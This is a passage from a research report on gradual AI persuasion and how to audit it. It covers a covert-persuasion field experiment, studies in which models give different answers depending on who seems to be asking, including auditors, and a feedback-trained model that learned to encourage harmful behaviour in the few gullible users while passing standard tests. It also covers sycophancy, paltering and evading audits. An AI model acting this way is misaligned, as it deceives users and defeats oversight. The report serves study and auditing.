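Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among the 24 per cent of respondents who had given the AI an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert group had moved by 0.099 SD. Among those who had done so in the week before, it had moved by 0.059 SD. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers warn against treating these figures as causal because they depend on what participants chose to talk about. If the pattern is real, though, the effect of a passing remark fades within days,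 much faster than that of the full conversations in the *Science* experiments, and infrequent remarks would have almost no chance to add up.

The timing also favors the open conversation in this comparison, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as it did in the *Science* conversations, it would be about 0.14 SD after a month, or four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

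### Whether more exposure had more effect

Velez and colleagues looked in two ways for growth in the effect over time and found none. The weekly surveys are weak evidence against such growth, because for most of the eight weeks, most of the covert group had not yet encountered the subject.

The other test used people's conversations from before the experiment to estimate how many openings they would give the assistant to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third's views shifted no further. That difference is only about one conversation in eight weeks. Even if the extra conversation had its full effect and none of it faded, it would add about 0.03 SD, and the margin of error is too wide to rule that out.

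Weak evidence suggests that exposure did matter. The assistant raised UBI more often when arguing for it than against it (3.0 conversations per person, compared with 1.8), and opponents of UBI moved by 0.057 SD while supporters moved by 0.022. The open conversation moved supporters nearly twice as far as it moved opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade in general. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and arguments for UBI were also more direct, so the number of conversations may not explain the difference.

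### What participants noticed

People with the covert assistant agreed slightly more than the control group that it was "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. These differences are barely statistically significant. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

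The covert assistant raised the impression of persuasion by 0.128 standard deviations and moved opinion by 0.034. The open conversation had about 12 times the effect on that impression and about 11 times the effect on opinion. Hiding the aim therefore reduced suspicion and persuasion by similar proportions. On this evidence, a company gains little from being subtle beyond fewer complaints.

This counts against the idea that small pushes escape notice altogether. However, the average rating could be slightly higher without many people having worked out what the assistant was doing, and the survey did not ask them to name the subject. Participants also had more reason for suspicion than ordinary users, because the consent form told them they might encounter persuasive information.

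To test whether a pushier assistant would have driven people away, the researchers took 437 opening messages that had led the covert assistant to mention UBI and generated new replies to them under the openly persuasive instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a model trained to predict which replies users prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67 per cent of pairs, and in 80 per cent of those where the openly persuasive reply also raised UBI. The scores are only a proxy for real users' preferences, but they support the researchers' view that a company would suffer commercially if its assistant argued harder.

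### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. UBI is an obscure issue, so a chatbot would probably have less effect on views on abortion or a presidential race. Participants also earned money for using the assistant, and the platform steered them towards economic subjects.

Other features of the study held persuasion back. The researchers used only instructions to make the assistant argue. They didn't give the model extra training in persuasion, which raised a small model's effect by about half in the *Science* experiments, and they didn't slant the sources it searched. Four weeks is also a short time to build the kind of trust that Barnes and Amodei worry about. Fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters volunteered, and those who did were more politically engaged than most, which may have made them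 harder to persuade.

The UBI instruction also tested an unusual form of influence, because it required the assistant to bring up a subject the user had not raised. In the earlier example, the voter asks about rents himself and gets an answer that favours one side. An assistant can slant an answer like that by leaving things out, without having to introduce the subject.

The social media pilot comes closer to his case, because the assistant only had to slant its side of a conversation that was already about the subject. The one-sided version was instructed not to volunteer any harms, and it steered web searches towards favourable studies. Like the assistant in the UBI experiment, it was told to hide its aim, but its effect was about five times as large, so secrecy can't explain why the UBI effect was so small. However, the pilot's participants had not chosen the topic themselves.

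The experiment also did not test advice on choices such as an analysis method, a treatment or a fitness tracker, where some of the largest effects of AI influence have been recorded. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice has become the largest use of ChatGPT, at 28.1 per cent of requests. A company that wanted to steer purchases would therefore have many opportunities, without waiting for users to raise a particular topic such as poverty. The experiment could not measure sycophancy either, because the assistant always argued against the user's view.

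If the covert effect grew by 0.034 SD every eight weeks and never faded, it would reach 0.22 SD in a year, about 60 per cent of what one open conversation achieved in minutes. This is an upper limit, and passing remarks on a single issue are unlikely to come near it because their effect appeared to fade within days. A lean that affected answers on many subjects could push users more often, but nobody has run that experiment.

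### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

Openings were scarce on other political topics besides UBI. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.04 per cent of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3 per cent immigration and 0.7 per cent the war in Iran, although the midterm elections were weeks away. Studies of two companies' chatbots give a wider view. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a week in September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of ChatGPT users shared a year of their conversations, and a language model classified 3.4 million of them by subject.

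| Conversations | Politics in general | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues' platform, August–September 2026 | – | 0.7% |
| Claude in the US, late September 2026 | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Claude in the US, Election Day | about 10% | over 5% |
| ChatGPT panel, July 2025–June 2026 | 7.8% | – |

The broad category of political conversations overstates how common political discussion is. In the Rutgers University panel, 53 per cent of these conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43 per cent were about society at large. The panel's 65,689 adults averaged about 52 conversations each, so the average person had about four political conversations in the year and fewer than two about society at large. At that rate, even the shift in belief from a full persuasive conversation would mostly have faded before the next one. But 53 per cent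 of the panel had no political conversations at all, and others must have had dozens. Heavy users would be exposed to persuasion much more often, but people who follow politics closely also tend to be the hardest to persuade.

When people do ask about politics, they rarely check the answer. Panel members asked for evidence in 0.22 per cent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 per cent. When they disputed an answer, they mostly restated a view they already held. These figures are a minimum, because people may have checked some answers elsewhere. But users would seldom ask a chatbot to justify a slanted answer.

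The Election Day figures give more reason for concern than the yearly averages. On that day, the share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was about ten times its late-September level. Persuasion on the day of a vote only has to last until the ballot is cast, so the fading of its effect offers little protection. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* also finds that people seek more political information near elections, and quotes a New York Times report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes the same habit.

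Most people who asked Anthropic's chatbot about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In September, only 0.01 per cent of all US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic. But people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Advice is likely to have the most effect on those votes, because few people have a firm view beforehand. Answers to requests for information can also influence voters, since an answer about where a candidate stands has to leave some positions out.

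### Campaign texts and an experiment on Reddit

Political campaigns have to reach voters before their chatbots can try to persuade them. In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that these chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the industry expected a revolution, while others called political texts an annoying tool that AI would not improve.

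Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which moved about 20 per cent of people, the campaign would have persuaded roughly one targeted voter in 300. That would be a respectable return on a cheap text message, but far below the effects in the experiments. People who reply to a campaign's texts may also support it already.

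An experiment on Reddit had much more success, partly because its audience had asked for an argument. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write replies there, and abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch reports that the AI accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98 per cent of real users. In a similar earlier test, in which OpenAI paid people to rate GPT-4o's arguments, the model ranked only around the 78th percentile.

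The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to argue with a machine. The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the lies make it more realistic, because real manipulators would lie too.

The lies complicate a comparison with fabricated content because they are themselves fabrications. A reader who learned that the rape victim did not exist would have a specific false claim to reject. The study therefore can't show how well GPT-4o would have done with honest arguments alone. It is good evidence that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory who don't know they are in a study, if they are already willing to listen. The percentile ranks the accounts against other users and does not measure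 how far anyone's view moved.

### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli bases the case against real-world AI persuasion largely on the midterms. Tadepalli argues that if the Republicans' AI-made advertising had worked, there should have been a late swing towards them that the polls partly missed, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign propaganda has done no better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else did.

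The polling argument works only for late changes in opinion. If an assistant had slowly shifted its users' views over the previous year, those users would have told pollsters their new views, and the polls would have matched the result. Tadepalli's evidence is mostly about advertising and social media posts, and the essay explicitly excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

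Simon expects AI persuasion to be limited for the foreseeable future because it is hard to get people's attention. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would help a campaign but not transform it.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, is less sure what the missing effects mean. Judging by experiments alone, current models would rank above professional persuaders, but Linch places their overall ability between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch also points to the job market. Software engineers adopted AI very quickly, and industries that depend on persuasion should have done the same if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, but their uptake seems ordinary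 for office work. Linch still considers superhuman persuasion reasonably likely in the near future, and counts long relationships and movement-building as part of it, which single-conversation experiments don't measure.

All three writers explain well why a stranger with a persuasive chatbot has trouble finding an audience. Companies that make popular assistants already have an audience, so in their case the results of Velez and colleagues are more informative than campaign texts or propaganda.

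Elections and polls can't settle whether a small effect exists. Even with a control group and 2,566 respondents, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a gain of 1 percentage point in their hypothetical vote from zero. In a real election, the effects of candidates and news, along with polling errors of four points, would hide an effect of that size. Tadepalli presents strong evidence against the idea that AI already sways elections at will, but that evidence would look much the same if assistants were swaying one voter in a hundred.

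## What an audit of accumulated influence must measure

Researchers can't tell from an election result whether assistants are swaying one voter in a hundred, so they have to look for the influence more directly. They have two methods. In an output audit, the auditor sends prompts to a system and compares the replies. In an outcome study, researchers compare the beliefs of people who have used the system with those of similar people who haven't.

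An output audit can reveal a model's lean before it has changed anyone's mind, but it can't establish whether the lean has had that effect. An outcome study can establish this, but it takes weeks or months and often thousands of people, and the company may have replaced the model before the results are in.

### Testing a model with ordinary requests

Many early audits gave chatbots political questionnaires with multiple-choice answers. People rarely use chatbots that way, and models often take different positions when they can answer freely. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore built *IssueBench* from requests that people had really made. They collected the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations and used a model to find 32,100 English ones about political issues. Software grouped similar messages, and the researchers drew 212 issues, such as cryptocurrency regulation, from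 the groups.

They also took users' requests for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank. For example, a request for a poem about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a poem about any issue, with the user's misspelling of "poem" left in. This produced 3,916 templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", which gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 prompts, or about 2.49 million.

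In November 2024, the researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models and collected five replies to each prompt. Another model sorted the replies into five grades, from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a separate category for refusals. It sometimes confused neighbouring grades but almost never graded a favourable reply as critical. If at least half of a model's replies on an issue got the same grade, the researchers counted that grade as the model's default stance.

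OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues when the wording was neutral. The stance was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and favourable or critical on the other 111. Few people would object to its criticism of domestic violence, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

An audit can show whether a model favours gender-inclusive language by examining 5,000 replies to 1,000 differently worded requests, but not from one essay in favour of it. Gradual influence therefore does leave something to refute once enough replies have been collected.

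### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model then scores each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
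- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Uneven coverage is the kind of bias most relevant to gradual influence, and it was among the three most common kinds. OpenAI notes that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct". The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests from opposite political sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

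| | Röttger and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.49 million prompts | about 500 prompts | 1,350 pairs of prompts |
| What varies | Issue, wording and writing task | Slant of the question | Side the user asks from |
| What the grader scores | Stance | Five kinds of bias | Equal help for both sides |
| Grader | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. But two models can agree because they both miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

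OpenAI also applied its method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. Most of those replies are about non-political subjects such as recipes and code. In the Rutgers University panel, 7.8 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were political. If political conversations also accounted for 7.8 per cent of replies, the estimate would mean that less than about 0.13 per cent of political replies showed signs of bias. That is still very low, but the grader scores each reply separately, so it could miss a tilt too slight to mark down in any one reply, even if a thousand replies all tilted the same way.

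An outside audit by Forum AI found much worse results than OpenAI did. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because a badly chosen source was enough to fail Forum AI's test. Estimates of how often chatbots are biased therefore depend heavily on what each test counts as a failure.

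### How many conversations reveal an open lean

Velez and colleagues draw a reassuring conclusion from their field experiment. Covert persuasion, they argue, "must show up in what a chatbot says", so outsiders can find it. Their own assistant brought up universal basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The chance that an auditor sees no mention in n conversations is

0.966ⁿ,

which falls below 5 per cent at n = 87. Anyone who read 87 representative conversations would therefore have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention.

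An auditor who already suspected that the lean concerned the economy could find it faster by asking about that subject. At the 30 per cent rate in the researchers' trial of the instruction, nine conversations would be enough. Finding a lean that appeared in one conversation in a thousand would take about 3,000 conversations.

An ordinary assistant will sometimes bring up basic income too, so a mention alone does not show a lean. Suppose the ordinary assistant does so in 1 per cent of conversations. The auditor would then need about 580 conversations with each assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two apart. Software can run that many in an afternoon, so an open lean is easy to find.

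Grok's "white genocide" replies were even easier to detect because the same claim kept appearing in answers to unrelated questions. Users could notice it without a theory of political neutrality, a comparison group or any calculation.

The estimate of 87 depends heavily on the sample being representative. An auditor's prompts may differ from what users type, and a dishonest company could switch off the hidden instruction for any account that looked like an auditor's. Persuasion must appear in the outputs that users receive, but an auditor may never see those outputs.

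### No agreed neutral answer

The assistant that gives a voter one party's arguments first, and slightly more space, stays on the subject throughout. Its ordering is easier to test than the space it gives each side. In 200 answers about two-sided disputes, a fair assistant would put each side first about 100 times. If one side came first 120 times or more, the auditor would have good evidence of a lean, because chance alone would produce that result for a given side only about 3 times in 1,000. But this test works only if somebody thinks to count the order and the questions do not favour one side.

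Omission is harder to measure. If there are 12 true and relevant arguments about rent control and an answer has room for five, there are 792 ways to choose them. An auditor who wants to call one selection slanted has to say which selection would have been neutral. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses", but an answer with five of the 12 arguments is not comprehensive, and people on each side will disagree about which five are balanced.

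Public opinion is one possible baseline. Röttger and colleagues compared models with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on a website where volunteers answer political questions. On 17 of the 20 issues that matched, the models were closer to the Democrats. But a majority can be wrong about the facts. The researchers also could not say why the models leaned that way. A model may, for example, support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness, without aiming to favour a party.

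Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of public opinion but misses any lean they share. The eight models in the same study were very similar. The clearest exception was Qwen, the only one developed mainly in China, which wrote more favourably than the others about China's political system.

Anthropic's paired prompts test whether a model treats both sides equally, so they don't require a neutral answer for comparison. That is an advantage, but the test covers only requests for one side's case. A model could write equally good essays for landlords and tenants and still favour landlords when someone simply asks why rents are rising. Equal treatment is also the wrong standard where the evidence is one-sided, as it is on whether the climate is warming.

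The most practical baseline is the system's own past behaviour. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check whether a chatbot starts giving more politicised answers to the same prompts. This would detect the effect of a new instruction, but not a political slant present since the first release.

### Different answers for different users

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that one extra sentence in the prompt reversed the apparent politics of six leading models. The researchers used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. For a self-described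 progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent, a much smaller change, probably because the models had less room to move in that direction.

The researchers then asked the models who was likely to be asking the standard questions. In 94 per cent of responses, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic, and three quarters of the time they identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but telling the models outright that the question came from an academic hardly changed their answers, as one would expect if they were already responding as though it did. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean under standard conditions is real, but argue that it shows how the models answer auditors and may be a poor guide to what a conservative user receives.

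*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 conversations that were closer to ordinary use. In each, a scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, asked a political question and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, the answers from OpenAI's system moved towards each user's view, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and with almost nobody else. Grok adapted its answers to conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. An average over all users could make OpenAI's system look moderate even though it had agreed with people at both ends of the political spectrum.

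Every system agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that didn't do the same on politics were able to adapt but were following a policy.

A stored memory can have the same effect without any small talk. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 midterms, gave them identical search results, and varied only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted the cited sources to the political right and increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. OpenAI's bias test leaves out web search, so it would not detect slant introduced by the choice of sources.

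Hagar had to use open-source software because researchers can only partly control memory in commercial products and can see little of how it works. The results may therefore differ from what ChatGPT's or Claude's own memory would produce. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests commercial memory systems. It puts a user's biased remark in an invented earlier conversation and checks whether the remark affects later answers, while most sycophancy tests put the remark in the same prompt as the question.

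The companies' tests also stop after a single reply. Timoneda cites research in which several turns of sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Geng and colleagues found that models that have debated for ten rounds may change their recommendations even after their stated opinions have settled. A longer questionnaire would therefore not be enough. The auditor would have to give the model a task at the end of a long conversation and look at what it does.

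An audit also goes out of date. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. The average position stayed flat, so a bias score would not have shown the change. A provider may also alter a model during an audit without changing the model's name. Hagar's software can run its tests in random order so that such a change does not affect one group of prompts more than another.

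### Harm to a small minority

A model can learn to treat a few users badly and everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use with the model, which acted as a therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2 per cent, whom the prompts described as gullible or dependent, rewarded encouragement of their harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged them, while still advising the rest properly.

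The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the scores but removed little of the behaviour. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data gave somewhat better results, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The experiment is two years old and its simulated users were cruder than real ones, but later events have made part of it look realistic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that it had not specifically tested for sycophancy before release. In Anthropic's later study of Claude conversations, users rated distorted exchanges more favourably than average. Neither case shows a deployed model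 singling out vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

An auditor would need 149 randomly chosen user profiles to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 2 per cent of users. Most audits use one default user. Even 149 profiles would not be enough if they left out the details the model uses to identify vulnerable people.

### How many people an outcome study needs

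An outcome study is a randomised experiment in which one group uses the system under test and the other uses a comparison system. Researchers measure both groups' beliefs before and after. If the groups are the same size, the number of people each one needs is roughly

2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² = 15.7/d²,

where d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that a study should raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is really there, which researchers call 80 per cent power.

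The formula gives about 120 people per group for the 0.36 SD effect of one open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, and about 13,600 for the 0.034 SD effect of covert persuasion. The second effect is roughly a tenth as large, but the study has to be more than a hundred times as big because the formula divides by d squared.

Measuring beliefs beforehand greatly reduces the number of people a study needs. Most of the differences between people's final answers on basic income existed before the experiment, and researchers who know the earlier answers can subtract much of that variation. Velez and colleagues used up to six earlier answers from each person, which also reduced the effect of careless replies. With 2,566 people and no adjustment, their estimate would typically have been off by about 0.04 SD by chance, more than the effect they found. The adjustment cut this error to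 0.018 SD. With the same adjustment, a new study would need around 3,000 people per group instead of 13,600.

Repeated questions may commit people to their first answers, as Jakesch and colleagues feared, and may draw attention to the subject on which the researchers want influence to go unnoticed. Researchers cannot rely instead on asking people afterwards what they used to think, because people misremember.

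The formula requires even larger samples when only a few people are affected. If 2 per cent of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, and a study would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. A study that recruited only from the vulnerable 2 per cent would need fewer than 20 per group, so knowing whom to study can matter more than having a large sample.

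### Following a belief through a conversation

Measuring beliefs only before and after also misses the changes in between. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their view. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. One group of 44 barely moved, with an average final shift of 0.039. The other 40 shifted a lot early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back, ending with an average shift of 0.437. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group well. However, the sorting method was bound to produce two groups, so the real division may be less sharp.

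Asking people to rate their views after every reply suits studies of open persuasion. But someone who has to rate her view of rent control after each reply about her household budget will soon work out what the study is about. For covert influence, a short survey every week or two, covering several subjects, is probably as close as researchers can get to measuring views after every reply.

Simulated people would be much cheaper, and many studies use one language model to play the person another is trying to persuade. Moore and colleagues found these stand-ins unreliable. A model judging human likeness gave real participants' conversations and ratings 80 out of 100, and those of ordinary simulated participants about 65. A naive persuader also swayed the simulated participants too easily. A more elaborate simulation, which explicitly recorded related beliefs and updated them after each argument,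 scored 81. That is promising, but the judge was itself a language model, and the simulation covers one conversation, not months of use.

### A disappearing comparison group

The field experiment on basic income compared two assistants that differed only in a hidden instruction. It could measure the effect of the instruction, but not the effect of the models on all their users, because both groups used the same models. To measure that, researchers need a comparison group of people whom AI has not influenced, and such people are getting harder to find. Those who still avoid AI differ from its users in many other ways, and they read articles and emails that other people wrote with its help.

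Paying a random group to stop using assistants for a while, much as Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, would not reveal a lasting shift in views that had already happened, which is the kind that matters most. If assistants had already shifted views in both groups, the groups would differ only as far as the shift faded among those who stopped.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues found a way around the problem for vocabulary. They first ran what amounts to an output audit, in which they had OpenAI's models edit human writing and recorded which words became more common, with "delve" at or near the top. They then looked for those words in podcasts, covering 824,634 episodes in a later version of the study that runs to April 2026. They used a classifier to screen out scripted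 speech, so the speakers were choosing their words as they talked.

The researchers used other words as the comparison group instead of other people. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a mixture of words it neither favoured nor avoided, whose combined use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mixture's later course gave an estimate of how often the favoured word would have been used without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above that estimate. In education and business podcasts it was a little over 30 per cent above, though the education figure could be chance, and in sports podcasts there was no rise.

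Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in earlier months, they found no such change, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain the increase.

An experiment with 496 people directly tested whether users pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. During a picture game, the chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. Participants used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people, or 3 per cent, had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

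Like a slanted answer about rents, "delve" was never false or out of place, and hardly anyone would have complained about a single use of it. Its spread could be measured because dated records of speech went back years before ChatGPT, the release date was known, and one company's model dominated the market for about 18 months. But the effect was temporary. By 2026, podcasts in several categories used "delve" less than expected, after it had become a well-known sign of AI writing and newer models had largely dropped it.

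Opinions leave a much poorer record than vocabulary does. Few people state their view of rent control on a podcast, and rents, elections and the news also affect those views, while rarely affecting anyone's use of "delve". Several companies now share the market, so the effects of their models' different leanings may be hard to separate. Picking up a word from a chatbot is also very different from adopting its politics. The study's design could still be useful for beliefs. Researchers could audit a model's output to establish which arguments it favours, then check whether those particular arguments become more common in dated records such as letters to newspapers or open-ended survey answers.

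### Access to real conversations

*Tailored to you* (2026) shows why auditors need to see how people actually use personalised assistants. In the study, 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about them came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. A user who tells an assistant more gives it more to adapt to, so the replies that most need auditing may be the hardest for an outsider to reproduce.

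The companies have the conversations and publish figures from them, but outsiders can't check those figures. Users can also donate their logs, as members of the Rutgers panel did. Röttger and colleagues relied on similar collections, including 652,100 conversations from people given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 90,700 shared through a browser plug-in. However, donors are volunteers and may hold back the conversations about illness, family quarrels or loneliness, where influence is most worrying. Their logs also contain private information about other people.

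The law gives researchers limited help. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if regulators designate it as one. Timoneda writes that whoever controls an assistant's alignment controls a form of political speech "subject to no external check on its political content".

Even a complete log records only what the assistant wrote to one person, not what it would have written without a hidden instruction or a stored memory. An auditor with access to the company's system could take a donated conversation, remove the instruction or memory, and generate the reply again several times. Velez and colleagues replayed conversations in this way on their own platform, under different instructions. Comparing the replies with and without the instruction or memory would show what it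 had added, without anyone having to agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

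## How gradual influence can be contested

Senator Ossoff was in a good position to contest the fake video because he knew it existed, could deny having said the words, and could name the campaign that made it.

The voter whose assistant has favoured one party for a year is in a much weaker position. He may not know that his view of rent control has moved, and he cannot point to a false sentence. Even an audit that found a lean could not show that it had changed his mind. If he complained, the company could reply, perhaps truthfully, that nobody had told the assistant to favour anyone.

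Corrections and warnings might help a person notice or resist the influence, and laws and company rules might give them someone to hold responsible. Researchers have tested corrections and warnings, but mostly in single conversations where a chatbot argued hard for one side.

### Correcting what a chatbot said

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

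| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Fact-checks rated 91 per cent of the theories false, yet most models were about as effective at promoting them as at arguing against them. But arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it.

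If the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the second. On average, the correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people almost 6 points more sceptical than at the start.

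Warnings about deepfakes have been much less effective, perhaps because they were brief notices and this correction was a detailed argument. The correction also came within minutes, from a system that could answer the specific claims people had just heard. Anyone correcting a year of answers about rents would first have to collect them and work out what each had left out.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. In about 15 per cent of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began to present accurate facts. But when it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

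A rule requiring accuracy would probably restrain a slanted assistant less on rent control than on conspiracy theories. A model defending a false theory soon runs short of good evidence, but it could argue for or against rent control using only true claims.

People in the first experiment showed little sign of wanting to complain. Their trust in AI rose more after a chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory to them than after one argued against it, and they rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased.

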